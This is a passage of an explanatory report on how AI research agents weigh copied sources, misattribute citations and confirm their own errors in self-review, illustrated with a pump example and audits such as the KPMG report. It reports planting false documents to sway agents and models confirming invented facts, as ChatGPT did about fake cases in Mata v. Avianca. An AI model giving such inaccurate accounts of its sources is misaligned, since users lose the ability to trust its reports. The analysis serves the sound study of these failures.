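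Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media account's table appeared twice, the models preferred its answer to the government's. The average shift in preference was 33.9 points when the two copies carried different account names and 30.0 points when they carried the same name. When both names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6.2 points. Repeating the table therefore had a much larger effect than adding a second account name. Instructing the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

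These models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, so an agent may behave differently. Zhu and colleagues found no consistent increase in adoption when they added more false documents after the first. The first document may already have had most of the effect, because there may be no page that directly refutes an invented conclusion. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, the input always included a contradicting table. The pump case is closer to those tests, since the data sheet contradicts the three copies. Zhan and colleagues also found that research agents favour evidence that appears in many passages.

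The position of false documents in the search results made little difference in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Adoption was 66.2 percent with the false documents at the front of the results and 64.5 percent with them at the back. Moving trusted sites up the list while leaving the others in it would therefore probably bring little benefit on its own. The apparent authority of the source and the style of the document did affect adoption, but a dishonest publisher can imitate both.

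Agents that search the real web show a similar weakness. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers about risky medical treatments with and without Google Search. In the cases reviewed by hand, the agent was usually more inclined to accept the treatment after searching, often because it had retrieved unreliable pages such as anecdotal blogs.

### The arithmetic of copied sources

How much should three agreeing pages count for? Suppose that before searching, the probability that the pump's limit is 9 bar is 0.2. The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, here 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that a page is four times as likely to give 9 bar if that is the true limit as it is if the limit is something else. Finding such a page multiplies the odds by 4. If the pages are independent, each one does so again:

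final odds = 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 are a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. But a copy would give 9 bar whether or not the figure was true, because its writer only looked at the first page, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Three copies of one page therefore count as a single page, which gives odds of 0.25 × 4 = 1 and a probability of 0.5.

Often nobody knows whether a page is a copy. Suppose an independent writer gives 9 bar with probability 0.8 if that figure is true and 0.2 if it is false, again a factor of 4. If the second page has an even chance of being a copy of the first, it gives 9 bar with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the figure is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Its factor is therefore 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 instead of 4. A third page with the same chance of being a copy also has a factor of 1.5.

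| Pages giving 9 bar | Factor | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One page, or three copies of one | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Three pages, the second and third each with an even chance of being a copy | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Three independent pages | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 16 | 0.94 |

The calculation should also include the data sheet. Suppose the maker is 50 times as likely to print 6 bar when that is the true limit as when the limit is 9. Seeing 6 bar on the data sheet then divides the odds on 9 bar by 50. If the three pages are copies, the probability of 9 bar falls to about 0.02. If they are independent, it is about 0.24, slightly above the initial 0.2, so the data sheet nearly cancels out their evidence. Both results depend on the assumed factors of 4 and 50.

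A model doesn't do this calculation when it reads search results. In the repetition test by Schuster and colleagues, a second copy from the same account should have changed nothing, but it had nearly as much effect as a copy from another account.

### Telling copies from independent sources

The following procedure works for a person auditing a report or for an agent with a search tool:

1. Write the claim down exactly, with the model number, the unit and any conditions. Set aside pages about anything else.
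2. On each page, look for how the writer could have known. Follow each link or credit back until you reach a measurement, an original document or a witness.
3. If a page names no source, look for details that two writers would be unlikely to produce separately, such as the same misspelled model number or the same odd rounding.
4. Compare dates, using archived versions where they exist. A page can't be the origin if another page had the figure first.
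5. Group the pages by origin and count each group once. Put pages of unknown origin in a single group.
6. Search for a document that would settle the question, and leave the disputed figure out of the query. A search for the pump's name plus "9 bar" favours pages that contain "9 bar".

Oumi's 56 percent figure shows why links are worth following. The Times, Ray and Search Engine Journal all give it as a share of correct answers, but they rely on one source, because Ray and the journal credit the Times, and the Times credits Oumi. Oumi's own page shows that the figure is a share of all answers, for 158 questions.

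Links won't help in the pump example, because none of the three pages credits the article it copied. The agent would have to find an unusual detail that the pages share. Ray's leftover pizza is ideal, since any page that mentions it almost certainly derives from her article. The figure "9 bar" on its own is much less distinctive.

Rewriting can hide copying altogether. A blog post by the marketing company Something Inc. credits Ray's account but claims that she invented the September 2025 update and planted it in several posts. The post merges her discovery with her later test. Without the credit, a program comparing the two texts could classify them as separate, conflicting accounts. People also change claims when they repeat them in conversation. Search Engine Journal reports a study in which "best X" lists made up nearly 44 percent of the page types that ChatGPT cited, including some lists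 in which companies ranked themselves first. Germain, apparently recalling the same study in his interview, gave 44 percent as the share in which companies had ranked themselves first.

The procedure also fails when two pages share a cause but neither copied the other. Two site owners might ask the same chatbot for the pump's limit and publish the same hallucination in different words. Deliberate planting is harder still to detect. Zhu and colleagues used one false conclusion to generate papers, news stories and blog posts under the names of different institutions, so step 2 would end at a different institution each time. Tracing can also fail because the original page is gone, as it did when Ray deleted her article after other sites had picked it up.

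Removing duplicates automatically is also risky. Ten shops that copy the data sheet correctly form one group, and so do three pages that copy a mistake, so counting groups would give both figures equal weight. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates isn't trivial in realistic systems and is inappropriate without regard to the source. An agent should keep each group's origin beside its figure. For the pump, that means reporting 6 bar from the maker's data sheet and 9 bar from three pages whose origin it couldn't establish.

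## Checking quotations and citations

An agent can find good pages and still misreport them, because each rewrite on the way to the final report can change a sentence's meaning. The citation often stays attached, so readers see no sign of the change.

### How a sentence changes on the way to the report

Suppose the technician also asks how long the pump's shaft seal lasts, and the agent finds a retailer's blog post about a laboratory test. The sentences in this table are invented.

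| Stage | Sentence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's blog | "A laboratory's 2022 test suggests the seal may last five years in water below 40 °C." | |
| Extracted note | "In a 2022 test, the seal lasted five years in water below 40 °C." | The hedge is gone, so an estimate has become an observation. |
| Summary | "The seal lasts five years." | The date and the temperature limit are gone. |
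| Merged draft | "The seal lasts five years in continuous use." | "Continuous use" comes from a sentence about the motor in the maker's brochure. |
| Final report | "The retailer's tests show that the seal lasts five years in continuous use." | The retailer only described someone else's test, but the report cites its blog as the origin. |

Each change could pass as ordinary editing. But a technician whose pump circulates water at 70 °C would now expect a seal to last five years, though nobody had tested it at that temperature.

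In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced real sentences through three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. According to one AI-Q note, the accounting firm PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5 percent of its annual fee income. The cited press release contained the investment figure but not the percentage, which came from pages the note didn't cite.

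In another AI-Q run, the search service's summary included a commitment by the US Space Force to put tracking data into shared databases, but none of the pages it summarized contained that commitment. The next agent repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the final report cited those articles too. In a third run, an agent invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including command-line options. The agent writing the report reduced this to a general remark and kept a link to the official documentation. Readers could have found the error by trying the invented commands, but the report no longer included them.

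To find where mistakes arise, Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each agent with the input that agent had received, over 20 research tasks. They counted unsupported content and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes. Components that summarized or excerpted a single page made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of cases. AI-Q's search service, which summarized all the results for a query together, made mistakes in 62 percent of its sentences.

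AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker models for some jobs than for others, which explains part of this difference. However, TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and its mistake rate still rose from 14.9 percent in single-page summaries to 50 percent in research notes and 92.5 percent in the final report. Combining sources therefore seems harder than summarizing one.

Direct quotation avoids rewording, and a program can check a quotation by comparing it with the page character by character. This finds any altered word but doesn't detect a quotation that stops too soon. If a data sheet reads "9 bar test pressure, 6 bar maximum in operation", quoting only "9 bar" is exact but dangerous. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8 percent of AI-Q's excerpts and 6.4 percent of MS-Agent's left out necessary context.

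### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a report's citations support its claims. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have enough support from their citations, counting only claims that need a citation.

precision = supporting citations / all citations

recall = supported claims / all claims that need a citation

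Take a report with ten such claims:

| Claims | Citations on each claim | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the report's nine citations support their claims, so its precision is 67 percent. Six of its ten claims have support, so its recall is 60 percent. If the writer deletes the bad citations on claims 7 and 8, precision rises to 6/7, or 86 percent, but recall stays at 60 percent because the reader has no more evidence than before. An agent could raise recall by attaching every page it found to every claim, but its precision would fall sharply. An audit that reports only one measure can therefore make a poor system look good.

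Neither measure tests whether the cited page is accurate. A report of ten false claims, each copied exactly from the page it cites, would score 100 percent on both.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A correct citation can still give a false impression of where an answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from its training and then looks for a document that supports the answer. In their example, a model has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might correctly cite a document that states this, but it might also cite one about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

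Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Citation precision measures only whether the document supports the statement.

To look for post-rationalization, they tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They asked it questions that Wikipedia can answer and gave it five documents with each question. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of a different document, where it had no meaningful context. Then they asked the question again with the altered document included.

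When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57 percent if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else. This is good evidence that the model sometimes chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that it had settled on its answer before choosing citations, because the test couldn't measure how the model formed its answer. The test also covered only one model, from 2024.

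Some systems are designed to add citations after the text is written, as Anthropic's 2025 research system did with a separate citation agent. These citations may well be correct, but they are weaker evidence than they appear to be. An agent that has already written "9 bar" can find the reseller's listing and cite it without comparing the figure with the maker's data sheet.

It is less clear how much a citation increases trust. Wallat and colleagues list greater user trust among the aims of citations but call for more research into the effect. Wan, Wallace and Klein found that scientific references in a text did little to persuade models, but Schuster and colleagues found that most models preferred some kinds of source to others. A well-known name beside a claim may therefore influence a model more than the presence of a reference.

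A developer can also require an agent to use only information that has citations. Hirsch and colleagues gave this instruction to the agent that writes AI-Q's final report, and uncited statements fell from 48 to 13 percent of its errors. However, an agent following this rule can still use a false note if it has a citation, and must leave out true notes that lack one.

### What the audits found

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research products in *DeepTRACE* (August 2025). A judge model compared each statement in an answer with each source the product listed. Precision ranged from 31 percent for GPT-5's ordinary web search to 79 percent for its deep research mode.

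The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5 percent for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5 percent for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with its citation precision of 58 percent, unless most of its accurate citations belonged to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant. The paper also gives two values for Gemini's precision, 50.3 percent in a table and 40.3 percent in the text. In a sample of 100 checks, the judge's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62, so small differences between products are unreliable.

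In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC (2026) checked separately whether a citation's link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. They gave 14 models the same kind of search agent and had a model judge relevance and support. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of cited pages were relevant. Support was much lower, ranging from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

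Support also fell when the agent could search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. That fits the finding that combining sources causes more mistakes than summarizing one. But longer research may also lead the model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The values for two calls are probably rough, since a report based on so little searching has few citations. GPT-5.4's decline came mostly at the two ends of the range, with little change between 10 and 100 calls.

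The method may have made the support scores too low. A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The judge also scored uncertain cases as failures. For the relevance test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support test had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down. The paper reports 130 research queries, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on only about 30.

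On their 20 tasks, Hirsch and colleagues measured recall of 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent lost some of its score because its final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit was still competitive with MS-Agent on a standard measure of report quality, so a high score on that measure doesn't guarantee that the citations support the text.

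On a larger set of 50 questions, AI-Q had a precision of 87.6 percent and a recall of 64.5 percent, meaning that most of its citations were good but about a third of its claims lacked adequate support. A model again did the judging, and in a check on 50 sentences it chose the same error category as human annotators 76 percent of the time.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two other benchmarks, which give different figures again. In DeepResearch Bench, citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. In DRACO, whose tasks are drawn from real Perplexity use, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench and got much lower scores, though with different models. Scores evidently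 depend heavily on how citations are measured, so comparing different audits can't show whether citations are improving over time.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations and found that only five accurately cited real sources. Another 28 appeared to be altered versions of real sources, usually with a reworded title and sometimes with the wrong author or date. The remaining 12 were too vague for GPTZero to identify. GPTZero benefits from finding such errors because it sells tools that detect machine-written text and faulty citations, and it promotes one of them at the end of the article.

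GPTZero also judged whether the sources it could identify supported the claims attached to them. Combining its two lists gives these counts:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The figure of five in 45 therefore measures how accurately KPMG identified its sources and gives little indication of whether its claims had support. A check of titles alone would have rejected one citation because its title was wrong, even though it led to a Salesforce survey that supported the claim. The same check would have accepted a correctly titled article about the bank UBS that didn't describe AI agents at work.

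Some of the case studies resemble the invented example about the shaft seal. KPMG's report said the Austrian energy company Verbund ran AI agents that used weather forecasts and managed household appliances. The closest source GPTZero could find was a press release about Verbund's investment in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up whose product works at commercial and industrial scale. The report apparently merged the two companies and added details found in neither. In another case, the evidence for a Japanese railway's AI agents was a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

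The Financial Times checked several case studies with the organisations involved. According to International Accounting Bulletin, UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called those about it "not accurate", and Transport for London called the description of it "misleading". These organisations know what their own systems do, so their responses are stronger evidence than GPTZero's analysis, but they cover only a few of the cases.

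KPMG withdrew the report. In a statement, it announced a review of "the circumstances surrounding its publication" and said it expects staff to follow its guidelines on responsible AI use, including human checks of content and sources. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* quotes the statement from The Register. KPMG did not say in the statement whether AI wrote any of the report. GPTZero infers from the pattern of errors that AI wrote some of it, arguing that a person would not reword titles so consistently.

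### How faulty citations return to circulation

Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report before it was withdrawn. GPTZero also shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing it, but two conversations are too few to establish how often that happens. One widely repeated claim, which the report attributed to "KPMG research", was that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. A KPMG survey of chief executives published the same month gave 71 percent for a similar question. A reader who traces the 55 percent figure to KPMG may stop there, since KPMG seems to be both the publisher and the origin.

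Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls such repeated errors "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. He argues that reports from large consulting firms spread errors easily because both people and AI systems treat the reports as credible.

Coverage of the KPMG affair contains similar changes. GPTZero estimated that around half of the claims with citations "appear to be fake or misattributed". The Indian Express changed this to nearly half of all the report's claims and dropped "appear to be". TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* describes some of the citations as "totally fake", whereas GPTZero concluded only that it couldn't identify 12 of them. People may have written these articles, so claims could change this way without an AI agent.

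An invented reference could spread the same way. If an author copies it from a bibliography without looking up the work, two publications will cite it. An agent that searches for the title would find both bibliographies and might conclude that the work exists.

Withdrawing a report doesn't correct the articles and notes that already repeat it, and a corrected edition may keep the same conclusions. Deloitte's Australian firm had to partially refund the government for a report written with the help of AI. As Fortune (2025) reports, the firm wrote in the revised version that its updates "in no way impact" the findings and recommendations. That may be true, but any finding that has lost its source needs a new source.

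### The order in which to check a citation

The following order puts the cheapest checks first:

1. **The source exists.** Open the link, or find the work itself on its publisher's site. An entry in someone else's bibliography isn't enough. If the title is slightly wrong but the source is identifiable, correct the reference and continue.
2. **The source supports the claim.** Find the exact passage and read the text around it. Compare the subject, number, unit, date, conditions and any hedge with the sentence in the report. If the claim has two parts, find support for both.
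3. **The source is the origin.** Trace the claim back in the same way as for copied pages, and repeat the second check on the original. If the original is unavailable, the report should describe the claim as second-hand.
4. **The claim is right.** Compare it with an independent source or a measurement.

Software can do most of the first check and help with the second, although the audits show that automatic judges often disagree with people about whether a source supports a claim. The third and fourth checks usually require a new search, which is worth the effort when an error could injure someone or when a later job will reuse the claim.

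In the pump case, the reseller's listing exists and gives 9 bar, so it passes the first two checks. It fails the third because it gives no source for the figure. The maker's data sheet shows the figure is wrong.

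## When an agent's review of its own work confirms an error

When the pump agent compares its draft with its own notes, the review leaves the 9 bar figure in place. A review can also replace a right statement with a wrong one. Reflection makes a report more accurate only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and researchers have measured how often it does each.

### Why a reviewer repeats the writer's mistake

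In most reflection loops, the same model writes and reviews, with a different instruction for each task. If it learned something false in training, it will probably accept the same falsehood when it reviews. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how stable such errors can be in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*. They put 702 questions about technical documents to DeepSeek-R1, such as when a document came out or which earlier one it replaced, and collected five answers to each. For 439 of the questions, at least four of the five answers were wrong and the answers agreed with one another. For those questions, asking again to check the first answer would usually have produced the same wrong answer.

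The reviewer also shares the writer's context. By the time of the review, the pump agent is working from a summary that omits the data sheet's figure of 6 bar. Even if the data sheet were still in the window, everything the agent has written since treats 9 bar as settled, and the model continues from that text. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes a related effect. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and then supported it with further false claims, for instance by inventing factors for a prime number. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its mistakes and GPT-4 87 percent. The models could detect most of these errors, but didn't do so once they had committed to an answer.

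Searching again may not help, because a query that includes "9 bar" will probably return the reseller's listing, which the reviewer may take as confirmation.

Judging an answer can also take as much knowledge as producing one. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers. The reviews improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6 percent of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had objected to a fault that wasn't there. Where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model most often repeated it. Similarly, a reviewer that doesn't know the pump's limit would see nothing wrong with the number 9.

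### What repeated review does to accuracy

Suppose that a share p of the claims in a draft is correct. In one round of review, the agent corrects each wrong claim with probability c and spoils each right claim with probability b. The share correct after the round is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

The first term counts the right claims that survive the review, and the second counts the wrong claims that the review corrects. The share stops changing when the review spoils as many claims as it corrects, which means pb = (1 − p)c. Solving for p gives the limit:

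p* = c / (b + c)

The limit doesn't depend on how accurate the first draft was. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − b − c, so if the draft starts at p₀, the share correct after t rounds is

pₜ = p* + (1 − b − c)ᵗ (p₀ − p*)

Two hypothetical agents each produce a draft that is 80 percent correct. The first checks its draft against its own notes, with c = 0.10 and b = 0.05. The second checks its draft against the original documents, with c = 0.60 and b = 0.02.

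| Rounds of review | Compares with notes | Opens the originals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 78% | 90% |
| 2 | 76% | 94% |
| 5 | 73% | 97% |
| Limit | 67% | 97% |

The first agent is twice as likely to correct a wrong claim as to spoil a right one, and its report still gets worse. Out of 100 claims, it corrects 2 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition for a review to help:

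c > b × p / (1 − p)

If 80 percent of a draft's claims are correct, a review makes the draft more accurate only if the share of wrong claims it corrects (c) is more than four times the share of correct claims it spoils (b). If 95 percent are correct, c has to be more than 19 times b. A reviewer that spoils 6 percent of correct claims would therefore make a 95 percent correct draft less accurate even if it corrected every error, though it could improve a draft that is 80 percent correct.

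Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the same formula and tested it in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They used two rates that the same group had defined in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), one equal to c and the other to 1 − b. They estimated both from a single round, predicted the accuracy of later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones across eight models and eight sets of questions. For each review, they asked the model the question again and showed it only its latest answer, so an agent that keeps a long record of earlier rounds may behave differently.

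The formula assumes that b and c stay the same in every round. They probably don't for a research report, because the first round removes the obvious errors and leaves those that are harder to correct. An average also hides differences between claims. A reviewer could correct 10 percent of the wrong claims in a report, mostly arithmetic slips, and have almost no chance of correcting the 9 bar figure in any round. Reitich found that correction and spoiling rates varied with the difficulty of the problems, so average rates predicted poorly when the mix of problems changed. The limit is therefore more useful for predicting whether a report will get better or worse than for predicting its final accuracy.

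Review can also undo its own corrections, though most lasted in a test of *BiVerify* (2026), a method for checking mathematical answers. Of the 288 wrong answers that became right at some point, 261 were still right at the end.

### How much an approval is worth

Often the reviewer leaves a claim unchanged and approves it. How much more likely is the claim to be true? That depends on how often the reviewer approves false claims. Suppose it approves 95 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

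0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06

If a claim has an even chance of being true, this reviewer's approval raises the probability from 50 to about 51 percent. It would do equally little for the 9 bar figure in the earlier calculation, which three copies of one page left at 50 percent before the data sheet was considered.

An objection from the same reviewer is stronger evidence than its approval. The reviewer objects to 5 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, so an objection halves the odds that a claim is true, lowering the probability from 50 to 33 percent. But the reviewer doesn't object to 90 percent of false claims.

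Repeated approvals do little to raise the probability that a claim is true. If each approval were independent, it would take 55 of them to raise that probability from 50 to 95 percent. Approvals from the same model reading the same notes aren't independent, so 55 would fall well short. A reviewer that checked the maker's data sheet, and approved 95 percent of true claims but only 5 percent of false ones, would raise the probability from 50 to 95 percent with one approval. A log entry that reads "review passed" doesn't show which kind of review took place.

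The best-known example of a model wrongly confirming its own output is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's New York lawsuit against an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and his side's court filing cited decisions that didn't exist. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. It also answered that the others were real and could be found in standard legal databases. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

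ChatGPT would very likely have given the same reply about a real case, so its answer gave Schwartz almost no evidence of whether the decisions existed. The answer also came from the same model that had made them up. Searching for the decisions in one of those databases would have shown that they were fake.

### Planted errors in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

Comparing answers before and after a review shows how many changed, but not how a model comes to keep a false claim. Lu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The model often reconsiders earlier claims in that text, so it does a form of self-review before the user sees an answer.

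Lu and colleagues studied RFCs (Requests for Comments), the documents that define how the internet's protocols work, because they needed a subject in which they could verify every statement to follow false claims through the text. They generated "why" questions from 50 RFCs and built three false facts into each one. This gave them 863 questions, and they collected five answers to each.

For 484 of the questions, or 56 percent, at least four of the five answers failed to correct all the planted errors. For 92 questions, or 11 percent, all five answers corrected every error. The researchers left out the remaining third, which had mixed results. They then went through the reasoning for the 484 failures and recorded what happened to each false claim, both the planted ones and those the model had produced itself.

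| | Planted errors | The model's own false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per run | 2.95 | 5.25 |
| Adopted | 25.9% | 56.0% |
| Corrected | 28.9% | 34.2% |
| Rejected | 45.1% | 9.6% |

Every run in the table comes from a question that DeepSeek-R1 had mostly failed, so these rates don't describe the model in general. In those runs, the model corrected or rejected about three-quarters of the planted errors but still ended with a wrong answer.

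Lu and colleagues found part of the explanation in the second column. In some runs, the model recognised that a planted fact was wrong but then invented further "knowledge" that made the question's premise seem true. One question was why certain network nodes must validate a UDP checksum to prevent HMAC forgery. A checksum detects accidental damage to a message. An HMAC is a code that depends on a secret key, so it protects against forgery without the checksum. The model recalled this more than once, but each time it then supposed that the HMAC might somehow rely on the checksum and concluded that the RFC "likely mandates" the validation.

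The model rejected 45 percent of the planted errors but only 10 percent of its own. Having just produced a claim to support its argument may make the model less likely to reject it, or the planted errors may have been easier to spot. Either way, a reviewer that looks only for the original falsehood would miss the related claims the model added.

The same thing could happen to the pump agent if the technician asks which relief valve suits "the pump's 9 bar limit". To answer well, the agent has to dispute the 9 bar figure. If it accepts the figure, it might explain it with a reinforced casing that the pump doesn't have.

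#### Did reflection cause the errors?

Runs that ended in a hallucination contained more reflection. In the runs with planted errors, the model reconsidered its own reasoning 7.12 times on average, compared with 4.40 times in correct answers to "why" questions without planted errors. It also used more hedging words such as "perhaps" (25.67 per run, compared with 16.92). Each important false claim appeared about twice in the reasoning.

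Lu and colleagues report a 2.12-fold difference in reflection. That figure comes from their other group of hallucinations, on questions about dates and replaced documents, which are a different kind from the comparison group's questions. The "why" questions with planted errors are more similar to the comparison group's, and the ratio for them is 1.6.

Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucination, but their counts show only that the two occur together. Where a model's knowledge is weak, it will probably reflect more often and also be wrong more often, even if reflection does no harm. The planted errors may also prompt reflection, since a question with three false facts gives the model more to reconsider. A better test would compare the failures with the 92 questions on which the model rejected every planted error, but the comparison of reflection uses only questions without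 planted errors as the baseline. Reasoning was slightly longer when the model rejected every planted error (1,254 tokens) than when it failed (1,173). Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of misplaced confidence rests on reading the reasoning, because they didn't measure the model's confidence.

Their editing experiment comes closer to testing a cause. They took 40 hallucinated runs and found the first false claim in each. They inserted a correct statement in the model's own style before, at or after that point, deleted the rest of the reasoning and had a model continue from there. The model accepted 71.8 percent of the corrections but reversed only 22.5 percent of the hallucinated outcomes. Early corrections had more effect than later ones. In many of the failures, the model dropped the correction and then introduced new false claims.

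DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original reasoning, but a much smaller model derived from it wrote the continuations. The figure may be low partly because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to use the correction. The 22.5 percent is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 runs. Still, the result suggests that inserting the right fact into an agent's notes may not be enough to fix its later reasoning. For example, an agent could accept that the pump's limit is 6 bar and still recommend a valve that opens at 9 bar.

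### The dispute over self-correction

The 2023 papers on Self-Refine and Reflexion encouraged developers to add review steps to their systems. Later that year, Huang and colleagues objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In one of their tests, which Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its answers once. The score rose to 195 only when the researchers chose which answers the model should revise by checking them against the true ones, which a user who needs the review doesn't have.

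Even these totals leave c unknown. GPT-4 started with nine wrong answers and could have corrected between zero and nine of them during the review. It ended with eight fewer right answers, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Reitich therefore recommends recording each item's result before and after every step.

*Pride and Prejudice*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, offered a reason for such failures. It found that six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, rated their own output too favourably, and that repeated self-refinement increased this bias. The text became more fluent with each round, which may have raised the model's rating of it without making it more accurate. The bias was smaller in larger models, and accurate external feedback reduced it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey from the same year by Kamoi, Zhang and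 colleagues, found no consensus on when self-correction works.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their answers without any outside help. They report each kind of change as a share of all questions. Dividing by the number of answers that were wrong or right at the start gives c and b:

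| Task | Model | Correct before | Correct after | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Logic puzzles | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning, open-ended | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9% | 82.3% | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 85.1% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
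| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The logic puzzles ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model only has to go through the conditions one at a time. Review without outside help clearly works on these puzzles. On expert-knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose slightly, because it started with nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones and so had more to correct, but the gain could be chance.

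On the reasoning benchmark, gains also tended to be larger for subtasks whose answers other models had rated as easier to verify. Stav and colleagues didn't test summaries or long reports, but their results suggest that an agent can usefully review some parts of a research report alone, such as whether percentages add up, whether it has converted bar to psi correctly and whether two sections contradict each other. Checking the pump's pressure limit is more like answering the expert questions, since the reviewer either knows the figure or has to look it up.

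Even reasoning models, which learn checking as part of their training, rarely corrected wrong answers through reflection in *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The study examined eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems and treated everything after the first answer in each chain of thought as reflection. More than 90 percent of the reflections kept the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17 to 48 percent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

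A good reviewer should keep a right answer, so the 90 percent isn't an error rate. The method also doesn't count any checking a model does before its first answer. Still, the result shows that long reflection after an answer is weak evidence that the answer was ever in doubt.

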